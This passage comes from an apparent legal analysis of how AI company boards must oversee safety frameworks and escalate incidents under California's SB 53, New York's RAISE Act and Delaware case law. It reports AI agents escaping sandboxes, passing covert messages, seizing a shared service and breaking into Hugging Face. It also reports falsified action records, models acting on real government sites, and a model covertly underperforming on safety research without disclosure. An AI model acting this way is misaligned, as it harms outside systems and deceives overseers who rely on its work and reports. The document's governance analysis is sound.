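European rules bind many of the same companies. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could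 be fined up to $600 million.

### Which warnings the new laws reach

Suppose managers tell the board that they released a model before finishing a test that the company's safety framework requires. In 2025 this would have been a business risk in most circumstances, but in 2026 it is a breach of a California statute. The board has therefore been warned of lawbreaking, which is one of the conditions for a red flag, although a shareholder would still have to prove the others.

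Harm may be the hardest of these to prove. A $1 million penalty is tiny compared with the $191 million that Regions paid, and a judge might not regard it as a corporate trauma. A shareholder would probably need to show that something worse followed, such as an accident that the missing safeguard was meant to prevent. But directors who decide that an early launch is worth such a small fine have chosen to break the law for profit, which exposes them to a Massey claim.

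Many serious warnings remain outside these laws, mainly because each company writes its own framework and none of the three states sets a minimum level of safety. A company also lowers its legal risk by promising less. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps like pausing development. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If managers report that a model has become dangerous and that they have decided to continue anyway, the company may still have kept every commitment it made.

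The laws don't cover harms below the catastrophic level either, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, although other laws may. They also don't cover promises a company makes outside its legally required framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Departing from the voluntary policy therefore doesn't automatically violate SB 53, so directors need to know which document contains the promise.

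### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early public test of SB 53 came within weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, described it as the first that OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could remove those obstacles, but treated it as "High" as a precaution because it could not rule the possibility out.

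The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, then accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides. According to the Midas Project, a High rating in cybersecurity required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its capabilities. The system card described measures to stop people from misusing the model for attacks, but the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before release.

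OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. The model had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

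OpenAI's position that the wording is unclear has some support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted when the company adopted this version in April 2025, concluded that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards, and only for large-scale use inside the company. So at least one careful outside reader had found the text unclear long before anyone had a stake in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI also had about ten months to fix the wording.

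A more serious weakness in OpenAI's reading is that it made the safeguards depend on a capability that nobody at the company could reliably detect. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 version, lists long-range autonomy among the "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing tests. In February 2026 the company admitted that it still had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI also applied a weaker standard of caution to autonomy than to hacking in the same release. It assumed the worst about hacking because it could not rule it out, but it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because the model had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

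Directors who heard all this in February 2026 would have faced little legal risk. Managers had a plausible reading of an unclear rule, and an internal body of experts supported their finding about the model, so a judge would struggle to infer bad faith from a board that accepted both. A careful board would still have asked when managers adopted the reading. If emails showed that staff had expected to need the safeguards until those safeguards threatened the launch date, the reading would begin to look like an excuse for a breach.

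The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In November 2026 the office sued OpenAI after agents running on the company's experimental models attacked another AI company's systems. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But its title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the case may never settle what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. It does show that a broken safety promise can lead to a lawsuit under other laws.

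OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on September 1, announced that a new model had reached the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity under OpenAI's framework, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The April 2025 commentary had pointed out that the framework did not yet specify those safeguards. A company can violate the development requirement months before it schedules a launch, so directors who first discuss a model when it is ready for release will learn of a violation too late to prevent it.

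### Missed dates at Google and xAI

Missed deadlines are easier to judge than disputed wording. Google had promised governments that it would publish safety reports with its significant new models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report for it until mid-April. Before then, it told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, as the Midas Project pointed out, then released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and finished the framework in August.

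These were broken promises, but SB 53 was not yet in force. Today the late reports would probably be violations, since a large developer must publish its report no later than the model's release. Google might have tried to invoke an exception for models that a company shares mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate them, but that would be hard to argue for a product open to the general public.

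A report that arrives three weeks late may do no harm if the tests behind it were finished on time. The board should find out whether the company had finished them by the release date. If it hadn't, managers released the model without knowing how dangerous it was, which is a much more serious failure than a late report.

### Rules weakened before they would bind

A company can avoid breaching a rule by changing it. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter security requirements, Anthropic narrowed those requirements to exclude some insiders with access to the systems that handle model weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, publicised the change.

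There can be good reasons for such an amendment. Stopping a determined insider is very difficult, and a company may discover that it promised something no developer can yet deliver. But directors can't tell from the new text whether the change was justified or merely convenient. They need to know whether the company could have met the old rule when it dropped it. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and they observe that this leaves outsiders little basis for judging whether a change was sensible.

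SB 53 requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to let a company drop a safeguard, release a model without it the next day, and explain the change weeks later. If that reading is right, directors face a business risk after a late amendment, but there is no legal violation for them to ignore. For a board trying to prevent harm, however, a late amendment can be a better reason to investigate than a late report, because someone in the company saw that a rule was about to get in the way and removed it.

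### METR's reviews and Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had two awkward reviews in the autumn of 2026, both from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In October METR examined the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing their own goals was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of their safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

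METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

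In law, a model reaching a threshold and METR's criticisms both look like yellow flags. The policy anticipates that models will reach the threshold and sets out what the company must then do, so Anthropic would breach the policy only if it failed to do it. METR's criticisms are not findings of a breach, because a 
poorly supported risk report still counts as a risk report, and METR agreed with its conclusion.

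The board still has good reasons to ask questions, because directors can see what the public can't. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Directors can ask for that evidence, for the examples that made METR doubt the monitoring, and for what managers believed in August about the acceleration. METR's finding doesn't show that anyone knew the August estimate was too low when the report came out. If someone did, the report may have been a misleading statement about risk, which SB 53 prohibits, rather than a mistaken estimate.

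### Clovis Oncology

The closest court precedent for a broken safety framework concerns a drug trial. In the early 2010s, Clovis Oncology had no products on the market and depended heavily on an experimental lung-cancer drug called rociletinib. Under the trial's protocol, the plan for running the trial and measuring its results, a tumour counted as responding to the drug only if a later scan confirmed that it had shrunk. Managers reported response rates that included unconfirmed cases. The company publicised a rate of around 60%, but the confirmed rate was roughly half that. When Clovis disclosed the problem in November 2015, its shares fell about 70% in a day.

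In *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019), shareholders alleged that the directors had received reports showing that the published trial figures included unconfirmed responses, and had done nothing. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights let the red-flags claim proceed. He inferred that the directors understood the reports, partly because several had long industry experience and the board reviewed the trial regularly. He also wrote that boards must be especially rigorous when outside regulations govern a company's most important operations.

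A trial protocol is like a safety framework under SB 53 in that the company writes it and the law then holds the company to it. Clovis's directors could allegedly tell that something was wrong by comparing the reported numbers with the protocol's rule, without hearing from a whistleblower or a regulator. An AI company's board would be in a similar position if its papers showed that a required test had failed or never been run, while the company's published safety report implied that it had passed.

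The comparison is weaker where the framework is vague. The Clovis protocol gave a precise rule for counting responses, whereas OpenAI could argue for weeks about whether its framework required a safeguard. The consequences also differ, because American regulators can refuse to approve a drug, so bad trial data threatened Clovis's main hope of income. SB 53 gives California no power to stop a release, and the penalty for violating the law is small.

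### A commitments register

Directors can only notice a missed commitment if they know what the company promised. A commitments register lists those promises, with what makes each one due and what shows that the company kept it. The rows below use cases from three companies as examples, though a real register would cover only one. The last column lists the questions directors would want answered.

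| Commitment | What makes it due | What the record shows | Status | Questions for the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safeguards against misalignment | A High rating in cybersecurity, or, on OpenAI's reading, that rating together with long-range autonomy | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026. Substitute tests did not show long-range autonomy. | Disputed reading | Who chose this reading, and did they choose it before seeing the test results? |
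| Google: a safety report for each significant new model | Public release | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report in mid-April. | Missed date | Had staff finished the safety tests by the day of release? |
| Anthropic: measures for AI-accelerated research | A speed-up that the company observes or expects | Anthropic stated on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold. | Newly due, with no breach shown | Which measures now apply, and when did managers first expect to need them? |

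The register should also keep the old wording of any rule the company amends, with the date of the change and the next planned release. Without that history, if the company weakens a rule a week before launch, the register won't show the original commitment, and the company will appear to the board to have kept all its promises.

Someone other than the managers responsible for a launch should decide what goes in the status column. In the OpenAI dispute, the people who wanted to release the model had much to gain from the label "disputed reading" instead of "breach".

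### Self-improving AI and the limits of the new duty

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that directors already risk liability under their duty of oversight if their company uses AI that improves itself. The post defines this as AI that makes lasting changes to how it learns, becomes better at making further changes, and does so with little human approval. Such a system can overwrite the records that managers would need to explain its behaviour, so the board loses its source of information. The post also argues that because a company that skips monitoring usually does so to save money, the failure is deliberate and a court could more readily find bad faith.

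That last step is too quick, because companies routinely choose to save money on precautions, and Delaware law usually treats this as a business judgment. In the most relevant precedent, which the post itself discusses, hackers had used the software company SolarWinds' product to break into thousands of customers' networks. The Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight suit against the company's directors in 2022 because the shareholders had not pleaded facts showing bad faith. The post concludes from this case that a company's general counsel should present the control of self-improving AI to the board as a matter of legal compliance, not as a business risk.

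But a lawyer's choice of words can't create a legal duty. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it manages the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally, to follow that description, and to send the state regular summaries of its assessments. It does not prohibit self-improving AI or set a level of human supervision for it. Directors who knowingly let managers skip an assessment the framework requires are ignoring a violation. If they approve a fast, lightly supervised research programme that the framework permits, they are taking a business risk, possibly a reckless one.

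The argument is strongest on what directors know. The post distinguishes a board that nobody told about its duties under SB 53 from one that was told and ignored them, and concludes that only the second has a bad-faith problem. That fits the Regions decision, which depended heavily on one lawyer's complaint. A written briefing from the general counsel would therefore do more to expose a passive board to liability than any general theory about self-improving machines. The briefing would have to identify the particular rule and how the company was breaking it.

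The post concedes that a shareholder of a company too small for SB 53 to cover would have to build the whole case from what the directors knew about the risk and what they chose to do, and that no court has yet treated self-improving AI as a mission-critical risk.

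## Internal incident reports and where they stop on the way to the board

Directors learn about an incident inside a laboratory only if someone tells them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen agents get around similar restrictions about six weeks earlier. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote in September that the public still did not know whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about those earlier failures.

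### The Hugging Face break-in

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it was running ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. But the agents shared a service for installing software, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. Many were stuck, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

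Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

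The table follows the warnings through OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, and what they decided | Public sign that the Safety and Security Committee knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training posted on a message board and reached the internet. | An internal team saw both. OpenAI's report mentions no decision. | None |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents probing the internal network. | On-call responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board. They advised that the test could continue. | None |
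| July 4–7 | Agents' activity crashed the shared service. | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7. | None |
| July 8–13 | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not know. | None |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in. | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data. | None |
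| July 19–20 | Another alert showed agents active in OpenAI's systems. | Responders began stopping the tests, found the link and told Hugging Face on July 20. Executives received regular reports. | None |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role. | The public knew. | The announcement itself |
| July 24 | OpenAI described its review. | A spokesperson said the committee was overseeing it. | Yes |

OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face to July 11–13. Earlier accounts dated it to July 9. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) gave that date when reporting on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. On July 9, agents broke into a different outside system, an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal.

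### Where the warnings stopped

OpenAI's staff identified the message board twice before the break-in, in late May and on June 27. On July 5, according to the company, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. They handled the outage as a security breach with a known cause. Their staff removed the credentials that agents had misused, blocked the flaw that had given the agents control and reported it to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board as a side effect. On July 8, the day after testing resumed, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

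If those leaders had known about the previous six weeks, they would have had reason to doubt that closing one hole was enough. Agents had been looking for ways out since May and telling each other what they found.

The June 27 decision looks worse in hindsight than it probably did that day. A company that tests models' hacking ability should expect alerts that look like hacking. But the message board was unusual, because the agents using it should not have been able to communicate. An on-call responder could have escalated that without knowing whether the network activity was harmful.

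OpenAI published two accounts of the Hugging Face incident on August 26. It says in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) it says they "should have". The difference is important because OpenAI admits only in the post that someone ought to have acted. It also concedes there that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

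No outside investigator has supplied the missing names. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or the agents' earlier behavior in training. The first public sign of the committee's involvement is the spokesperson's statement in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). That statement was about oversight of the review and does not show that the committee knew anything before the attack.

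The committee might well have intervened if it had known. Not For Private Gain quotes testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its questions had delayed others. But those decisions were about releases, which come to the committee for review. The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no planned launch would have put it on the committee's agenda.

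### When the yellow flag turned red

In late May, OpenAI had a yellow flag at most. Staff had seen agents break rules in training, which happens often, and nobody outside the company had complained. The company's later investigation found a more serious incident that month, in which agents used Hugging Face login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this incident to the July break-in, and nothing in its report suggests that staff knew about the credential use at the time. If staff had known and told the board, directors would have had a warning about possible lawbreaking involving the same outside company as the July break-in.

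The June 27 alert made the pattern clearer. By July 5, responders knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system, and a careful board would have wanted to hear about that before testing resumed. But a court would probably have called it only a yellow flag, because managers could have told directors they had found and fixed the flaw. In the Boeing case, the judge treated problems that managers were working on as managed risks.

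The risk became a red flag on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to a break-in at another company. The break-in had already happened, so directors could be liable for ignoring that red flag only if something similar happened again. To hold directors responsible for the July attack itself, shareholders would need evidence that the directors knew about the earlier signs, and the public record contains none. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

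After July 20 the company took substantial action, stopping all training and use of the research model on July 25 and later pausing some training of models it did plan to release. It is hard to accuse a board that oversees a response on that scale of bad faith, even if the response proves inadequate.

### What officers must pass on

Managers have their own legal duty to pass warnings on. In January 2023, in *In re McDonald's*, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against David Fairhurst, the company's former global head of human resources. Shareholders alleged that Fairhurst had consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Laster rejected Fairhurst's argument that only directors owe a duty of oversight.

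Laster disagreed. Directors depend on officers for most of what they know, so board oversight would fail if officers could keep warnings to themselves. Officers must try in good faith to set up a reporting system for their own area, and either deal with the red flags they see there or report them upward. Outside their own area, they generally have to report only especially glaring warnings. To hold an officer liable, a plaintiff must prove bad faith, as with directors.

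At OpenAI, the executives in charge of security and safety would be the obvious people to hold to this standard. But the June 27 warning seems to have gone no further than the on-call responders, who are not corporate officers. If it never reached an officer, no officer knowingly ignored it. The duty to set up a reporting system is more useful here, because an executive who runs security and never tries to make sure that serious alerts are escalated could be acting in bad faith even without having seen one.

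Shareholders will struggle to enforce this duty. The pension funds in the Boeing case sued officers as well as directors, and Yim and colleagues note that the court dismissed the claims against both. Because the funds had not shown that the directors themselves were likely to be liable, Zurn left the board in control of the claims against the officers too. If an officer hides a warning from the board, the directors usually face no liability for ignoring it, so they keep the power to decide whether the company sues that officer.

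### Anthropic's late discoveries

Staff also can't escalate an incident that nobody has noticed, as Anthropic's incidents in 2026 show. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. On July 30, it announced that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

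That review missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January and which Anthropic described in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found it in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a milder group of cases, in which models worked around restrictions on data, ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company called the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

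In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Taken alone, the false tip is a yellow flag, because it caused almost no harm and Anthropic responded once it knew. The delay should worry directors more than the tip, because a more dangerous action might have gone unnoticed for just as long. By October 9, Anthropic had made three disclosures in about ten weeks. The causes varied, but in both the January break-in and the Philadelphia case, a model acted on a real system and the company found out months later.

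This would come much closer to a red flag if directors learned that managers had restored live internet access without a reliable way to notice such actions, and another model then did serious damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one safeguard against that, an automated check for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get online. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

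### A model that quietly did worse work

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study of its GPT-6 Astra model. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure this, the company gave it matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Its responses did not disclose that the safety work was worse. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

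The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some of the work involved teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

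In law this is a yellow flag, since a model that does poor research breaks no statute and OpenAI investigated and published the problem itself. But it should concern a board more than the modest figures alone would justify, because directors rely on safety research to judge how dangerous a model is, and AI systems now do a growing share of that research. If a model covertly does a worse job of looking for flaws, a report that it found few may be falsely reassuring.

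Directors should therefore ask which of the company's safety conclusions depended on Astra's work. If managers replied that Astra's work had made a published safety report materially wrong, and that they did not intend to correct it, the company could be making a misleading statement of the kind SB 53 prohibits. A board that then let the matter drop would be ignoring a warning of lawbreaking.

### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

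California and New York set deadlines for reporting the worst incidents to the state. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report once it is in force.

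These deadlines apply to fewer events than a board should hear about. In California, a critical safety incident can involve death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a company loses control of a model, or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

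The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so the last category is the most likely to apply. The evidence on it is mixed. METR found that agents had worked on ways to falsify records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful falsifications. OpenAI replies that the attempts it saw did not affect the logs its monitors ultimately read, and that agents were mostly trying to fool automated graders, not people. The exception for tests is harder to invoke because ExploitGym tested hacking and was not designed to provoke deception of the company.

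A company that tells its board only about legally reportable events would not have told it about anything that happened before July. Even if the June 27 alert had qualified, California's rule would have let OpenAI wait until July 12 to report it, when its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

### Rules for escalating incidents

OpenAI has rewritten its rules since the attack. Automated monitors now read models' reasoning and actions and page security staff about the most serious cases at any hour. If the staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says this system would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By November, the monitoring covered all internal uses of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

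The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof that applied on June 27, when responders needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also writing triggers based on severity and deciding who may stop or restart work. But the plan in its technical report sets no time limit for telling directors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet California and EU rules, has a section on critical safety incidents that covers triage, investigation and external reporting.

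A board can add its own rules to such a system. The levels below are one way to do it for a company organised like OpenAI. The "head of safety" is a senior officer who does not report to anyone responsible for product launches.

| Level | Example | Who must hear, and how soon | Who can restart the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model cheats on a test but does not get around a security control. | The safety team logs it, and the committee sees quarterly totals. | The team running the test |
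| 2 | A model gets around isolation or monitoring but does not enter another system. | The head of safety, the same day | The head of safety |
| 3 | A model takes control of a company system or acts on an outside one without permission, or a Level 2 event happens again within 90 days. | The chief executive, the general counsel and the committee's chair, within 24 hours | The head of safety, after telling the chair |
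| 4 | A model seriously harms outsiders, or the company has probably broken the law. | The committee and the company's board, within 24 hours | The committee |

Under these rules, the message board would have been a Level 2 event in May. The June 27 alert would have raised it to Level 3, and the committee's chair would have heard about it by June 28, 13 days before the first compromise of Hugging Face. He might still have let the test continue, but he could have asked how agents in separate sandboxes were communicating and whether anyone had seen it before.

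The rule about repetition works only if the company counts near misses by the safeguard that failed, across every team and model. A near miss is an event in which a safeguard fails without causing serious harm. OpenAI's staff saw the May event during training and the June event during a cybersecurity test. If each team had kept its own tally, each would have recorded only one incident.

Thresholds also have to keep most alerts away from directors. When Anthropic searched its 481 million records, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, but the company found only the four serious incidents it already knew about. A committee that received even a small fraction of those alerts would soon stop reading them. The committee may also have little help, since its members are part-time directors and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone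 specifically to help oversee the company.

### Starting the clock

Boeing's 24-hour target for telling directors about significant incidents is a useful model. As Zurn describes it, the 24 hours start when Boeing becomes aware of an event, not when engineers have explained it. An AI company should do the same, and its first notice can be two sentences long. If the deadline depended on having an explanation, managers could delay a report for weeks by saying they are still investigating.

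Boeing allows itself more than 24 hours when that deadline is not "reasonably practicable", which makes sense when a crash site is on another continent. A laboratory that discovers an incident in its own logs has less need for the extra time. Without a fixed outer limit, it could also use the exception to delay its report until after the launch.

But aircraft incidents tend to have witnesses. Pilots, airlines and regulators will tell Boeing if part of an aircraft falls off, whereas an incident involving an AI agent may leave only a few lines among millions of records. Boeing's rule did not help with the missing bolts either, since the company had no incident to report until the door plug blew out. A time limit therefore needs a second rule requiring staff to search old records regularly for events they missed and report the results to the committee. For each late discovery, staff should report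 when the event happened and when they found it. Directors could then see that one event went unnoticed for two months and another for seven.

### A route around the product line

People who run a test usually want it to finish, and their managers may need its results before a launch. If they also decide whether to escalate an alert, they are judging a warning that could delay their own work. An on-call responder should therefore be able to send a Level 3 report straight to the head of safety and the committee's chair, without a research manager's approval. The product team can comment on the report but should not be able to hold it back or lower its level.

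The written rule also makes the duty from the McDonald's case easier to apply. An officer who receives a Level 3 report knows whom to tell and by when. If the officer doesn't pass it on, a shareholder has much better evidence of a conscious failure than a general complaint about poor communication would provide.

Staff will use such a route only if they think it is safe. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact and said OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. The company said all three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. In a joint letter, the three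 wrote that the dismissals had left colleagues "afraid to speak". Whichever account is right, directors could find out whether the fear is real by checking whether Level 2 and Level 3 reports fell after the dismissals while automated monitors kept finding as many incidents as before.

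## Whistleblower complaints and regulators' actions

A complaint, subpoena or lawsuit means that somebody suspects the company of wrongdoing. Delaware judges have often held that such a suspicion is not a red flag on its own. But some accusations deserve far more attention than others, and directors can usually identify them by checking a few facts inside the company.

### How courts treat accusations

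The retailer J.C. Penney settled a consumer class action, and the Los Angeles City Attorney also sued the company. Shareholders argued that the settlement should have alerted the directors to breaches of consumer protection law. In 2019 the Court of Chancery disagreed, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claim* (2019). Companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones, so a settlement does not establish that the claim was true.

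The same court dismissed a suit against directors of the pharmacy chain Walgreens, who had known that the government was investigating how the company sold and marketed insulin products. Hogan Lovells' *Clem v. Skinner* explains that the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, did not treat this knowledge as a red flag. She added that learning of lawbreaking in one part of a large business does not put directors on notice of a distinct problem in another. She also complained in her opinion that hindsight drives many oversight suits.

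Accusations can still amount to a red flag when there are enough of them. AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, had to report suspicious opioid orders to the federal government and either refuse them or investigate them before shipping. Shareholders alleged that its directors faced a steady stream of investigations and lawsuits suggesting that the company was failing at both duties. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2022) reasoned that a board's failure to respond to so many investigations and lawsuits would support a red-flags claim, but it dismissed the suit because a federal judge in West Virginia had found that the company complied with its duties. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal a year later.

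The legal steps differ in how much they reveal. A regulator can usually subpoena a company to hand over documents without first having evidence of a violation, but the list of requested documents still shows which product and which months interest the regulator. A lawsuit contains specific allegations, but they remain one side's account until a court tests them. A regulator's finding after an investigation is much stronger evidence, as it was against Regions.

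The content of an accusation matters at least as much as its legal form. A board can do little with an anonymous employee's claim that a laboratory's newest model is unsafe. It can do more if the writer runs the laboratory's biology tests, names a test and the date it failed, attaches the log and alleges that a manager left the failure out of the published safety report. That writer was in a position to know, and directors can compare the log with the report in an afternoon.

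### Garfield v. Allen

A shareholder can also put directors on notice by writing to them. In 2020 a board committee at ODP, which owns Office Depot, promised the chief executive share awards that could exceed 4.7 million shares, depending on the company's performance. A shareholder-approved plan capped such awards at 3.5 million shares per person per year. A shareholder wrote to the board to point out the breach and demand that it amend the awards. The committee instead adopted a new way of counting the shares, which brought the total under the cap.

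The shareholder sued, and in Garfield v. Allen, Laster (2022) let the claims proceed against all the directors, including those who had not approved the awards. *Chancery Court Accepts “Novel Theory” of Liability for Directors* (Weinstein, Luftglass and Blackman, 2022) explains his reasoning. Delaware law treats a conscious failure to act like an action, so directors may breach their duty if they learn of a clear violation and do nothing, whether they learn of it from a whistleblower or from the person who later sues them. The case ended in a settlement that cancelled the extra shares (Bloomberg Law, *Settlement Ends Claims that Office Depot Parent Overpaid CEO*, 2023).

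A plaintiff could write to the board, wait for it to do nothing and then sue over its inaction. Laster called this prospect "disquieting" and accepted the theory "with admitted trepidation". A plaintiff might also use a letter to revive a claim that was too old to bring, or to sue new directors who had no part in the original decision. Laster urged judges to watch for such tactics.

He also stressed how strong the facts were. The cap was unambiguous, and the board had an easy remedy because the chief executive was also a director, with a duty to help correct the award. If an outside consultant had received the shares, the other directors could have made a business judgment about whether to try to recover them.

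Because of these limits, many letters to AI companies would have little legal effect. A letter accusing OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex would have rested on wording that people seriously disputed. A letter saying that a large developer had released a new frontier model without the safety report SB 53 requires would be much closer to Garfield, because the rule is clear and the company can publish the report. The fear of manufactured red flags is therefore somewhat overdone, since a letter can't create the violation it brings to directors' attention.

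### OpenAI's confidentiality agreements

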